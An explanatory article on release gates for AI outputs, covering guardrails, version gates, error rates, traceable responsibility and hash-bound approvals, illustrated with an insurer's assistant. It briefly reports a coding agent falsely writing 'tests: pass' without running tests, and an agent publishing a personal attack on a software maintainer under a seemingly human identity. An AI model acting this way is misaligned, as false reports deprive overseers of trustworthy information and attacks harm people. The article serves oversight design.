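# Release gates for AI outputs: when to release, narrow or withhold an output that no one can answer for

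## What a release gate does

A release gate is a check that an AI system's output, or a new version of the system itself, must pass before users can see or use it. Software teams use a related term, quality gate, for the check a new build must pass before it goes live. A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another, can answer one customer correctly and mislead the next, so a developer may want to check each answer as well as each build.

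Most published gates test whether an output is safe or supported by evidence, but few test whether anyone can answer for it. This condition, called traceable responsibility, is met when an identifiable person or body had both the authority to release the output and the capacity to judge it. Authority is the recognised right to decide to release an output. Capacity is the time, access and understanding needed to judge the output before its release. Developers already use many of the parts that a gate that checks for this would need, including automatic checks and human approval, but making traceable responsibility a formal condition of release is still largely a proposal.

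### From draft to user

Suppose a health insurer's customer asks its AI assistant whether her plan covers a treatment her doctor has recommended. The assistant finds a policy document in the insurer's files that lists the treatment, and drafts a reply saying that the plan covers it. The draft agrees with the document, but nobody at the insurer knows who maintains that document, so nobody can readily confirm that it is still in force.

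A check can run at several points between her question and the reply she sees. Microsoft supports four in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output. An agent here is a system in which the model chooses and carries out steps, such as searching files or changing a record. In the insurer's case, the four points are the question, the search request, the policy document and the draft reply. The ownerless document arrives in the tool's response, so a check on sources could flag it before the assistant starts writing.

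A check's position affects what it can detect. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers of defence around a model. Training and standing instructions act before generation and shape what the model tends to write, but they don't check its output. An external guard, usually a separate classifier, reads the text that enters and leaves, but it can judge a reply only after the model has written it. Other defences read the model's activations during generation. Activations are the internal numbers from which the model computes each next token (a word or piece of a word), so these defences can react before that token leaves the system. Whatever the detector, Zhang and colleagues require the system to hold each token until it has finished the evaluations that the operator's policy demands. None of these layers can establish who maintains a policy document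 unless the insurer records and supplies that information.

Many assistants display text while the model is still producing it, so the timing of the check matters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In the default, synchronous mode, the guardrail holds one or more chunks of the response and scans them before the user sees them, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the chunks go out at once and the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds something inappropriate, it blocks later chunks, but the user may already have read the earlier ones. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because a system cannot edit what it has already sent.

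Strictly, only the synchronous mode is a release gate. The other mode is closer to monitoring, which means continuously observing a system in use, sometimes with the power to stop it. The difference matters for the insurer because the sentence about coverage may well be in the first chunk.

For agents, a release gate often holds back an action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action. It may act first and show the result to a person before committing it or continuing. Or it may run freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt for human input.

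Checks can also come after the user has the output, which is called post-hoc review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests before the company releases a new model, classifiers that steer or occasionally stop a response in real time, and later analysis across many conversations. Part of that analysis summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Such analysis may help the insurer find other replies that relied on the same document, but it comes too late for the customer who has already booked her treatment.

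### One answer or a whole version

A release gate can apply to a model version or to a single output. Tests before a version's release check how the system behaves over a set of sample cases, while an output scan checks whether a particular reply may go to a particular user.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, built a version gate for systems like the insurer's assistant, which retrieve documents and have a model answer from them. The gate runs the candidate version on a set of test cases and gives each case one of four results: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. One blocked case blocks the version. If no case is blocked, a single case that needs review or that the gate could not evaluate sends the version to a person. A separate statistical test estimates the probability that the candidate is worse than the previous version by more than a set margin,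 three percentage points by default. The test's result is block if that probability is 80% or higher, and manual review if it is from 50% up to 80%.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes another version gate, which ran for four weeks on an internal marketing assistant. The gate tested each build on a set of questions, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and returned promote, hold or rollback. A build had to meet five thresholds, including a 95% pass rate on safety tests and a cited source in at least 80% of the answers that called for retrieval. If a build fell below 70% of any target, the gate returned rollback. Over 38 runs, the gate flagged two builds for rollback, and it would have promoted both without the threshold on cited sources.

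Passing such a gate does not guarantee that any later answer will be sound. The insurer's assistant could do well on every test question and still send the doubtful reply in its first week, because the test questions may not include one that leads to that document. Checking one reply at a time, on the other hand, can fail to reveal that a new version has begun to leave out sources in a tenth of its answers. It also has to be faster, since a team can spend days on a version but a customer in a chat window expects a reply in seconds.

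### The four decisions

A gate on a single output can release the draft as it stands, narrow it, send it to a person, or withhold all of it from the user. Narrowing means releasing fewer or vaguer claims than the model produced, releasing the draft to fewer recipients, or permitting fewer uses.

If the insurer's gate releases the draft, the customer reads that her plan covers the treatment. If the gate narrows it, she might learn instead that a policy document lists the treatment, that the insurer has not confirmed the document is current, and whom to call for a binding answer. If the gate sends the draft to a person, a benefits specialist must then decide whether to release, narrow or withhold it. If the gate withholds the draft, the customer gets a notice that the assistant cannot answer.

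Existing tools offer different parts of this list. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes how to combine automatic checks with human approval to determine when a run should continue, pause or stop. The output checks can validate or redact a final answer before it leaves the system. Microsoft's controls either label risky content or label and block it. After an evaluation is complete, Zhang and colleagues' system releases the held text, returns a fixed refusal or outputs nothing further.

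A gate also needs a rule for when a check breaks or evidence is missing. It can fail closed, which stops the output, or fail open, which lets it through. OpenAI recommends failing closed in cybersecurity work when review times out or becomes unavailable. Similarly, Zeloni and colleagues give missing evidence its own category, which can lead to "not evaluable" or to manual review, but never to promotion. The insurer has to decide whether an empty field for the document's owner counts as missing evidence. If the gate has no such field, a missing owner will not trigger anything.

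Someone may later have to reconstruct the gate's decision, whatever it was. An approval record is a stored statement of who or what approved which exact output, on what evidence and for what use.

### Two errors, two rates

A gate makes a false release when it lets through an output it should have stopped, and a false block when it stops an acceptable one. Either error is easy to avoid on its own. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a guard can prevent all false releases by blocking everything, or all false blocks by passing everything.

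Sometimes no gate can avoid both kinds of error, releasing text that breaks the rule and withholding text that follows it. One theorem shows that, for a model able to produce any finite string of text, a perfect gate exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every string whether it breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, so every gate enforcing that ban will misjudge infinitely many strings. The theorem does not estimate how often a real gate errs in ordinary use, and it does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length. Its modest practical lesson is that whoever writes a rule about meaning should expect errors and say which kind is more tolerable.

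False blocks can also do harm. Amer and colleagues object to treating caution as automatically safe, since a blocked output may have contained a warning or a remedy. If the plan covers the treatment but the insurer's gate withholds the reply, the customer may put off care she needs.

Two rates describe how a gate trades one error against the other. They come from research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, trace the field to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, apply the same quantities to the publication of answers:

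coverage = released outputs ÷ all outputs

released risk = faulty released outputs ÷ released outputs

Suppose the insurer's assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are faulty. The counts below are invented.

| Gate | Acceptable drafts released | Faulty drafts released | Coverage | Released risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
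| Lenient | 855 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| Strict | 588 | 12 | 60% | 2% |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The strict gate cuts false releases from 45 to 12 but raises false blocks from 45 to 312. If a gate withholds everything, its released risk is undefined rather than zero, because the formula would divide by zero.

Released risk also depends on the drafts that arrive. Let π be the share of drafts that are faulty, f the share of faulty drafts that the gate releases, and t the share of acceptable drafts that it releases. Then, in Alpay and Alpay's notation,

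coverage: c = πf + (1 − π)t

released risk: r = πf ÷ c

The lenient gate releases 45% of faulty drafts (f = 0.45) and 95% of acceptable ones (t = 0.95). If an outdated batch of documents raises the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 30% and f and t stay the same, the gate releases 135 faulty drafts and 665 acceptable ones out of 1,000. Coverage falls to 80%, and released risk rises from 5% to about 17%. Released risk therefore means little unless it is compared with the risk of releasing everything. One real checker that Alpay and Alpay tested had a released risk of 33.8%, compared with 33.6% with no gate.

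The formulas count an output as either released or unreleased, so the gate's other decisions need a counting rule. A sensible one is to judge a narrowed output by the text the user receives, and to count a draft as unreleased while it waits for a person's decision. The size of the queue then needs to be measured as well. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured it for 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, where a policy either accepted the agent's verdict automatically or sent it to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same target of 76% reliability for agent and reviewers together, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The amount of human review depends largely on how well a policy can pick out the wrong verdicts, which accuracy alone does not show.

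### Who can be responsible

All these rates depend on somebody being able to tell a faulty output from an acceptable one. Nobody can yet do that for the insurer's reply. This matters for several reasons, which are easy to miss because "responsible" has more than one meaning. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

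Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with someone's position. Legal liability means that someone can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. In negligence, for instance, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Someone is morally responsible for an event if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could expect.

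Porter and colleagues accept that a model can cause an outcome and that an engineer can assign it tasks, but not that it can be legally or morally responsible. No legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, so a model cannot owe a legal duty or be liable for breaking one. Porter and colleagues argue that a model is not morally responsible because it cannot choose not to act as it does, and so is not a voluntary actor. Other philosophers point to its lack of consciousness or understanding. The legal argument still applies if someone rejects the moral one. Liability and moral responsibility therefore have to trace back to people and institutions.

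In the insurer's case, the assistant caused the reply and had the task of writing it. Role responsibility can't be traced, because nobody can identify who has the duty of keeping the policy document correct. The company, as a legal person, may still be liable if the answer is wrong, but that liability concerns who pays afterwards. The test for traceable responsibility requires a person or body that can establish, before the reply goes out, whether the plan covers the treatment, and liability doesn't provide one.

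The insurer also cannot make someone answerable for the reply just by putting the nearest employee's name on it. Porter and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for failures that began elsewhere. Amer and colleagues ask that overseers have enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what the system produces. A service agent who approves the draft but cannot find out whether the document is in force lacks the information needed to question or refuse it.

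## Deciding whether anyone can answer for an output

A gate that tests for traceable responsibility needs a criterion that the service agent's approval would fail. Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons developed part of this criterion, and a 2026 paper on AI-written software supplies most of the rest.

### The tracing condition

In the 2010s, diplomats and campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets. They meant that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Nobody had a detailed theory of what such control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons change. Tracing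 requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them or react morally in other ways, because of those effects and the role they occupy.

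Tracing is an old idea in theories of moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to outcomes that involve many people and machines. They discuss a pilot who relies on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. No pilot can inspect everything, so each relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility for an accident may trace back to one of them. The designers are obliged to build the system so that a pilot can make such checks without undue difficulty. By the same reasoning, whoever built the insurer's document library should have made it easy to see who maintains each document.

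One person has to meet both requirements. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. No one intends misuse, but no one satisfies the tracing condition. The insurer could easily have the same problem. Its engineers may know that the assistant sometimes retrieves old documents but consider coverage the benefits department's responsibility. The benefits department may accept that responsibility but assume that the assistant reads only current documents.

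The tracing condition is too loose for a gate on single outputs. It concerns a whole system, so a product manager who understands the assistant and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the condition without having heard of this policy document. The condition also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies it too. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe the wider idea of meaningful human control as still mainly academic, without a universally accepted definition.

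### Authority and capacity in the same hands

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a stricter definition for individual decisions. The paper is about companies where AI agents produce code, automatic tests check it and a person approves it.

An entity has authority over a decision if it has the formal right to trigger the decision, the result is irreversible or externally binding, and the organisation recognises the entity as the decision-maker. It can have authority without understanding the decision. It has capacity if, in the time available, it can reconstruct a justified account of what went into the decision, what happened to those inputs, and how the result could plausibly fail. Expertise alone is not enough. For example, a benefits expert with twenty seconds and no access to the document's history lacks capacity for the insurer's reply.

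Romanchuk and Bondar then define a responsibility vacuum. For a decision D and any entity E:

vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and for every E, not (E has authority over D and E has capacity for D)

The brackets matter because the same E must have both authority and capacity. An organisation may have many people with authority and many who understand the matter, and still have a vacuum because nobody is in both groups. The formula describes a decision that has already occurred, but a gate can check beforehand whether at least one E has both. If none does, releasing the output would create a vacuum.

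After an incident, a vacuum shows up as a chain of explanations that never reaches a person who can answer for the output. For example, the reviewer approved the code because the automatic checks passed, and the checks passed because the coding agent had reported that its work was complete. In one schematic case, the check only looks for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's output, which the agent can write without running any tests. Every component worked as specified, but nobody both authorised the change and understood it.

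The pilot also relies on a long chain of other people, but that chain can end with a mechanic who examined the aircraft. Relying on others therefore seems compatible with capacity, as long as someone at the end of the chain has examined the thing itself and the person releasing the output can find that out. In the insurer's case, the service agent relies on the assistant, which relies on the document, and no one vouches for that document.

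Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying software or making a payment. They note that researchers had already used the term "responsibility vacuum" for AI in healthcare. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often vacuums occur. They treat capacity as a standard to meet but do not offer a way to measure it, whereas a gate needs questions that staff can answer from records.

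### The problem of many hands

The insurer's difficulty is partly an instance of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems answerable for it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) take the problem from Nissenbaum (1996) and distinguish several forms of it. Responsibility can spread across the teams within an organisation or across the companies in a supply chain. It can also spread recursively, when agents start further agents or models train on other models' outputs. Finally, a company with enough market power can shield itself from rules that apply to it on paper.

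Language models usually reach the public through several organisations or teams. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, distinguishes the providers who supply a model, the integrators who build search tools and instructions around it, the deployers who put it to use, and the overseers. Suppose the insurer bought its model from one company and its search tool from another. The model company knows how it trained the model, the search company knows which folders the tool reads, and the benefits department knows the plans. Each can do its job competently without anyone checking the date of the policy document.

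Naming one person doesn't solve this if that person has no power. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. The evidence for this category is thin, with three passages in the literature they analysed and three in their interviews. It is still a useful counterpart to Romanchuk and Bondar's reviewer, who has authority without understanding. Chaturvedi and colleagues find a related weakness in the research itself, where authors often call for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule it.

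### A test in five questions

None of these definitions includes a procedure for applying it to a single output. The questions below turn the definitions into a proposed test, but nobody has yet measured how well it works.

1. Who may release this output, to this recipient, for this use?
2. What can that person see and check before the output has to go out?
3. Which source does each claim rest on, and who can vouch for that source?
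4. Who can correct the output, and the source behind it, if either is wrong?
5. Who hears a complaint, and can they get an explanation from someone who knows?

The question about release establishes whether someone has the authority to answer for the output, and the questions about checking and sources establish whether they have the capacity. The source question applies to each claim separately because one half of a sentence can be well supported and the other half unsupported. It also rules out relying on the model to vouch for its own output. If the insurer's specialist checks the reply by asking the assistant whether the document is current, she can't rely on the answer. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a comparable rule for education, research training and similar work, under which people may use opaque AI to draft something but must be able to audit and justify the released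 version without the original model.

A test before release should cover correction and complaints because an organisation may be unable to arrange them once something has gone wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a traceable record of how the system produced an output, and a defined route to correction and redress. The complaint question draws on a standard definition of accountability, which Nguyen and colleagues take from Bovens. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the affected public. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A complaints desk that can only apologise and close the ticket does little to meet this definition.

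According to the insurer's draft, the customer's plan covers the treatment. That statement depends on at least three claims: that she belongs to the plan the document describes, that the document lists the treatment, and that the document is in force. Suppose the insurer allows benefits specialists, but not service agents, to confirm coverage. The table compares the current draft with the same draft after the insurer appoints a manager to maintain the document.

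| Question | As the draft stands | With a manager for the document |
|---|---|---|
| Who may release it? | A benefits specialist | A benefits specialist |
| What can she check in time? | The customer's membership and the document's text | Membership, text, and the date on which the manager last confirmed the document |
| What does each claim rest on? | Membership record; document text; nothing shows that the document is in force | Membership record; document text; the manager's confirmation |
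| Who can correct it? | The specialist can contact the customer, but nobody may change the document | The specialist contacts the customer and the manager changes the document |
| Who hears a complaint? | The complaints desk, which has no one to ask | The complaints desk, which can ask the specialist and the manager |

The draft currently passes on authority but at least partly fails everything else, because one fact about one document is missing. The repair is simple and doesn't require a better model or a second reviewer, who would fail for the same reason if shown the same screen. Even with a manager in place, a reply that passes the test could still be wrong, because the manager may be mistaken. But someone would have had grounds for releasing it, and the insurer could find and fix the mistake.

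It is debatable whether a team can pass the test or only an individual can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one individual human, while Romanchuk and Bondar refer to entities. A team can reasonably be said to have capacity if its members can pool what they know before the deadline. At least one member should also know that the team will have to answer for the result, or the insurer could repeat the mistake of the programmers and commanders.

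The test also does not require a person to read every reply, which would be impractical in a chat window and tends to become a formality at high volume. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. A person sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must hand control back. Afterwards that person inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. In the paper's running example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines may look reasonable, but over a week it may turn away mostly students who want supervision. She would notice this pattern only by reading the decisions together.

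At the insurer, the head of benefits could authorise the assistant to state coverage whenever the document has a named manager who has confirmed it in the past 90 days. All other coverage questions would go to a specialist. Each reply would then need only a quick check that it falls within the authorisation. Romanchuk and Bondar also list ownership of whole batches or systems as a way out of the vacuum, though the owner then accepts a combined risk rather than judging each decision. How far the head of benefits can answer for a reply she has never seen depends on how similar the authorised replies are.

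### Conditions for a whole system

Some proposals ask whether a system is ready for use, before it has produced any particular output. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a deployment readiness condition for agent systems, which has five parts:

- The developers have documented how the components causally depend on one another, at every level.
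- Tests cover every combination of components that has any chance of being active together.
- Every party has documented its obligations, and the limits of its power to intervene, for the parties downstream. This document also sets how much weight each kind of responsibility carries.
- People have rehearsed the plans for responding to an incident.
- The developers have checked with users that the procedures for informed consent work.

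The insurer would probably have discovered the document that had no owner while meeting the requirements on documentation and obligations. The testing requirement is much harder to meet, because an agent with 20 tools that can be active in any combination has more than a million combinations (2²⁰ − 1). Meeting the condition also doesn't establish that someone can vouch for a particular reply, which is true of any check on a whole version. The condition works better as a step before the five-question test than as a substitute for it.

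Hu and colleagues also propose a way to divide responsibility after harm. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been absent:

κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without the party's decisions]

Suppose a wrong coverage answer was 90% likely with the old document in the library, and would have been 10% likely if the team in charge of the library had removed it. The team's contribution is the difference, 0.8. It counts towards the team's responsibility only if a reasonably informed team in that role should have foreseen the harm, so keeping poor records is no excuse. Any share of responsibility that the individual parties do not carry goes to an "institutional layer", which covers functions such as standards, certification and monitoring.

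The shares always add up to one only because the institutional share is defined as the remainder, so the total does not show that anyone can explain the error. By Hu and colleagues' own definition, the institutional layer bears the remainder only when it had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to. If no institution had both, the remainder belongs to no one, which is the vacuum Romanchuk and Bondar describe. Hu and colleagues' experiments tested only whether monitors could detect from an agent's early steps that its task was likely to fail. The monitors did considerably better than chance on four benchmarks, but the experiments did not test the readiness condition.

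Nguyen and colleagues instead list conditions under which nobody can be held to account. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and identified 20 conditions in nine categories, each with a diagnostic question. Several of the questions would suit a release gate, including whether an adverse outcome can be traced to a specific decision, data source or person, and whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

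They tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. An agent that can publish without a gate fails the five-question test at the start, because no known person authorised the post.

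The count of 17 needs some care because Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources and a single system, chosen partly for its high autonomy. Some of their questions, such as whether the system has legal personhood or can experience consequences, would also get the same answer for any current AI system. Their division of the conditions into three groups is more useful: those an organisation can fix with existing measures, those that would require new rules or incentives, and those nobody can fix because an AI system lacks the necessary capacities. The insurer's problem is in the first group, since the insurer can assign someone to the document.

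Baum and colleagues argue against relaxing the conditions for systems that cannot meet them. They would defer deploying high-risk agents until the technology allows real oversight.

### Whether a responsibility gap exists

A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm but no one is morally responsible for it, because no one had enough control over the outcome or could have foreseen it. Many people would say there is no gap for a gate to detect here, because the insurer chose to use the assistant and is therefore responsible for its replies. Philosophers have debated a general version of this objection for about two decades.

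Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts responses to responsibility gaps into three groups: people who doubt that the gaps exist, people who accept them but see little reason for concern, and people who accept them and are concerned. The doubters have a strong case. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there is no gap whether or not anyone is at fault for a harm. If nobody is at fault, no blame is missing. If blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, developers, manufacturers or regulators. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

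Others want to keep the concept, or some version of it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* criticises the views that the problem is false, that it is intractable, and that a new legal or technical tool would solve it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. As its title suggests, that argument concerns tragic choices. Whether a plan covers a treatment is a question of fact that the insurer ought to be able to answer, not a tragic choice.

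A release gate does not have to settle this dispute. Suppose the doubters are right and the insurer is fully responsible. The customer asks on Monday whether she can book the treatment. If the reply is wrong, the insurer's liability may get her money back months later, but on Monday she still won't know whether her plan covers the treatment. Liability doesn't correct the document either, so the next customer may get the same reply. The gate therefore has to check whether someone can explain the reply and repair it, even if the insurer is liable. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call liability without accountability "punishment without proof".

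The objection has some force. Liability gives the insurer a financial reason to look after its documents, and a well-run insurer may do so without any gate. The word "vacuum" is also an exaggeration if it suggests that nobody is responsible in any sense. But the insurer lacks a person who knows enough to justify the reply and has the power to correct its source. Romanchuk and Bondar concede part of the objection when they list the further option of the organisation accepting liability for an autonomous system. In their view, that formalises the vacuum for individual decisions without removing it.

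Baum and colleagues separate answerability from blame and liability. On their account, someone who is answerable owes others an explanation, which may be a justification, an excuse or, failing those, an apology. They argue that someone who puts an agent to work is answerable for harms within the scope of their role even when they did nothing wrong. This includes harms the person had no chance to foresee. Following Kiener, they argue that the person could have taken precautions earlier against that type of harm, and that taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against it. They also hold that principal and provider can each be fully answerable, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be shared out.

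So someone can owe an answer without being able to give one. On Baum and colleagues' account, if the agent declines a student's meeting with her supervisor, the student is entitled to an answer even if the supervisor cannot reconstruct why the agent did so. The insurer's customer is in a similar position, and having many responsible parties would not help her if none of them knew the document's status. Baum and colleagues' account covers only a single person supervising agents, not an institution, so it does not transfer directly to an insurer. Their distinction between owing an answer and having one still matters for a gate, because only having an answer can justify releasing the reply.

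### Acceptable risk as the alternative aim

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the debate should be about building machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable, not about blame. They speak of a control gap when the risk is too high. In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. They suggest four ways to close one: giving artificial agents moral agency, safety engineering, social control and meaningful human control, which is the only one of the four in which humans control the system itself.

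A serious challenge to a gate that looks for an answerable person is that it may favor a less accurate assistant. Suppose one assistant has a specialist behind every reply and is wrong in 3% of cases, while another has nobody behind its replies and is wrong in 0.1%. Most customers would reasonably prefer the second. A gate that approved the first and stopped the second would satisfy a principle but leave customers with more wrong answers.

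But an average error rate can hide the kind of fault that the insurer has. Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies a year, and 50 of them rely on the ownerless document. If the document is out of date, all 50 may be wrong, but that would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. The insurer might not count these errors at all, because counting an error requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows whether the document is in force. Someone with enough authority and understanding also has to decide how much risk is acceptable in coverage decisions. Measuring risk therefore depends on some of the same authority and capacity that the five questions test for.

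The two aims are closer than the dispute suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and is not meant only to find someone to blame after an accident. Baum and colleagues build on that work and describe their task as closing a control gap. For a reply about opening hours, where a mistake means a wasted trip for the customer, a low measured error rate may be all the insurer needs. For a reply about coverage, the insurer should also have someone who can find out whether the document is in force before the customer books.

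## Keeping an approval attached to the exact output

Suppose the insurer has appointed a manager for its policy document, and a benefits specialist checks and approves the assistant's reply. Before the reply is sent, another model shortens it to fit the chat window. The specialist approved "your plan covers the treatment if your doctor requests authorisation first", but the customer reads "your plan covers the treatment". The log records a qualified person's approval, although that approval was for the longer sentence.

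A genuine approval can also stop justifying sending a reply even when the text stays the same. For example, the customer may mention that she is asking for her husband, who has a different plan, or the manager may replace the policy document an hour after the specialist read it.

Software teams face this problem in code review, where a second developer approves a proposed change, or pull request, before it joins the main code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a guideline from an open-source security foundation, warns that without re-approval, a developer can alter the code after a colleague has approved it. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced fixes for three related gaps on the code-hosting platform. On protected branches, GitHub began rejecting a merge made on a developer's own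 computer if its contents differed from the merge the system had created. If a team turns on the relevant setting, GitHub also dismisses an approval when the version from which the change branched off shifts after the review. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. These gaps roughly match the insurer's changed text, changed document and changed question.

Drug companies have worked under a similar principle for longer. Under regulations that date from 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA 2024) requires them to link each signature to its record, so that nobody can use ordinary means to copy or move the signature and falsify another record.

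### A rule for publishing an approved answer

Alpay and Alpay examine how an application called Lightcap ties an approval to the exact AI answer that was approved. When Lightcap's checker, itself a language model, approves an answer, the program issues a receipt, a small record of the approval. The receipt contains a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a different one.

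Let b be the exact text about to go out and H(b) its hash, and let r and c identify the current request and contract. "Contract" here has no legal meaning. It is the set of things the answer has to do, including its goal, the points it must cover and any constraints on it. The receipt holds a status s, the hash h_b of the approved text, the request h_r and contract h_c that the approval was for, and a storage flag d. The program may publish the text only under this rule:

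Allow ⇔ Present(b) and not z and s ∈ S and d = true and h_b = H(b) and h_r = r and h_c = c

The first two terms require that the answer is not blank and that the program has not flagged it as "digest-only" (z). The other five compare the receipt with the situation at release.

| Term | Requirement | How the insurer's reply could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| s ∈ S | The receipt has one of two accepted statuses, "typed projection" or "independently verified" | No check ever approved the draft |
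| d = true | The storage system has confirmed that it saved the receipt | The log was offline when the approval came in |
| h_b = H(b) | The outgoing text has the same hash as the approved text | Another model shortened the reply |
| h_r = r | The receipt belongs to the current request | The customer now asks about her husband's plan |
| h_c = c | The receipt belongs to the current contract | The insurer now requires every reply to state the plan year |

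Lightcap's approver is a model, so none of these terms identifies a person. To test for traceable responsibility, the insurer would have to add the specialist's identity and her right to approve this kind of reply.

The hash covers every character, so correcting a spelling mistake voids the approval. A looser fingerprint would tolerate such edits but would also weaken the link between the approval and the exact output. *PP-Mark* (2026) describes a watermarking system for AI-generated images that uses an exact hash of the pixels, because different images can share a looser fingerprint. The danger is at least as great with text, where a small edit can change "covers" to "does not cover". It is probably easier for the insurer to shorten, format and translate the reply before the specialist sees it.

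### What the first proposition guarantees

Alpay and Alpay's first proposition considers someone who sees the receipt for one combination of text, request and contract, and tries to get the program to accept a different combination with it. The rule compares the request and contract directly, so changing either one fails. The person would have to find a second text with the same hash as the first, which is called a collision. The chance of success is therefore no greater than the chance of finding a collision in SHA-256, the hash function that Lightcap uses. The US standards agency NIST still approves SHA-256 for secure use, as Brömme notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

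The proof holds regardless of how good the checker is. It guarantees that the customer receives the text that passed the check, for the request and contract it was checked against, but that text may still be wrong. If the specialist misread the plan, her mistake reaches the customer word for word. In Alpay and Alpay's tests, Lightcap's own checker approved nearly all the unsupported answers.

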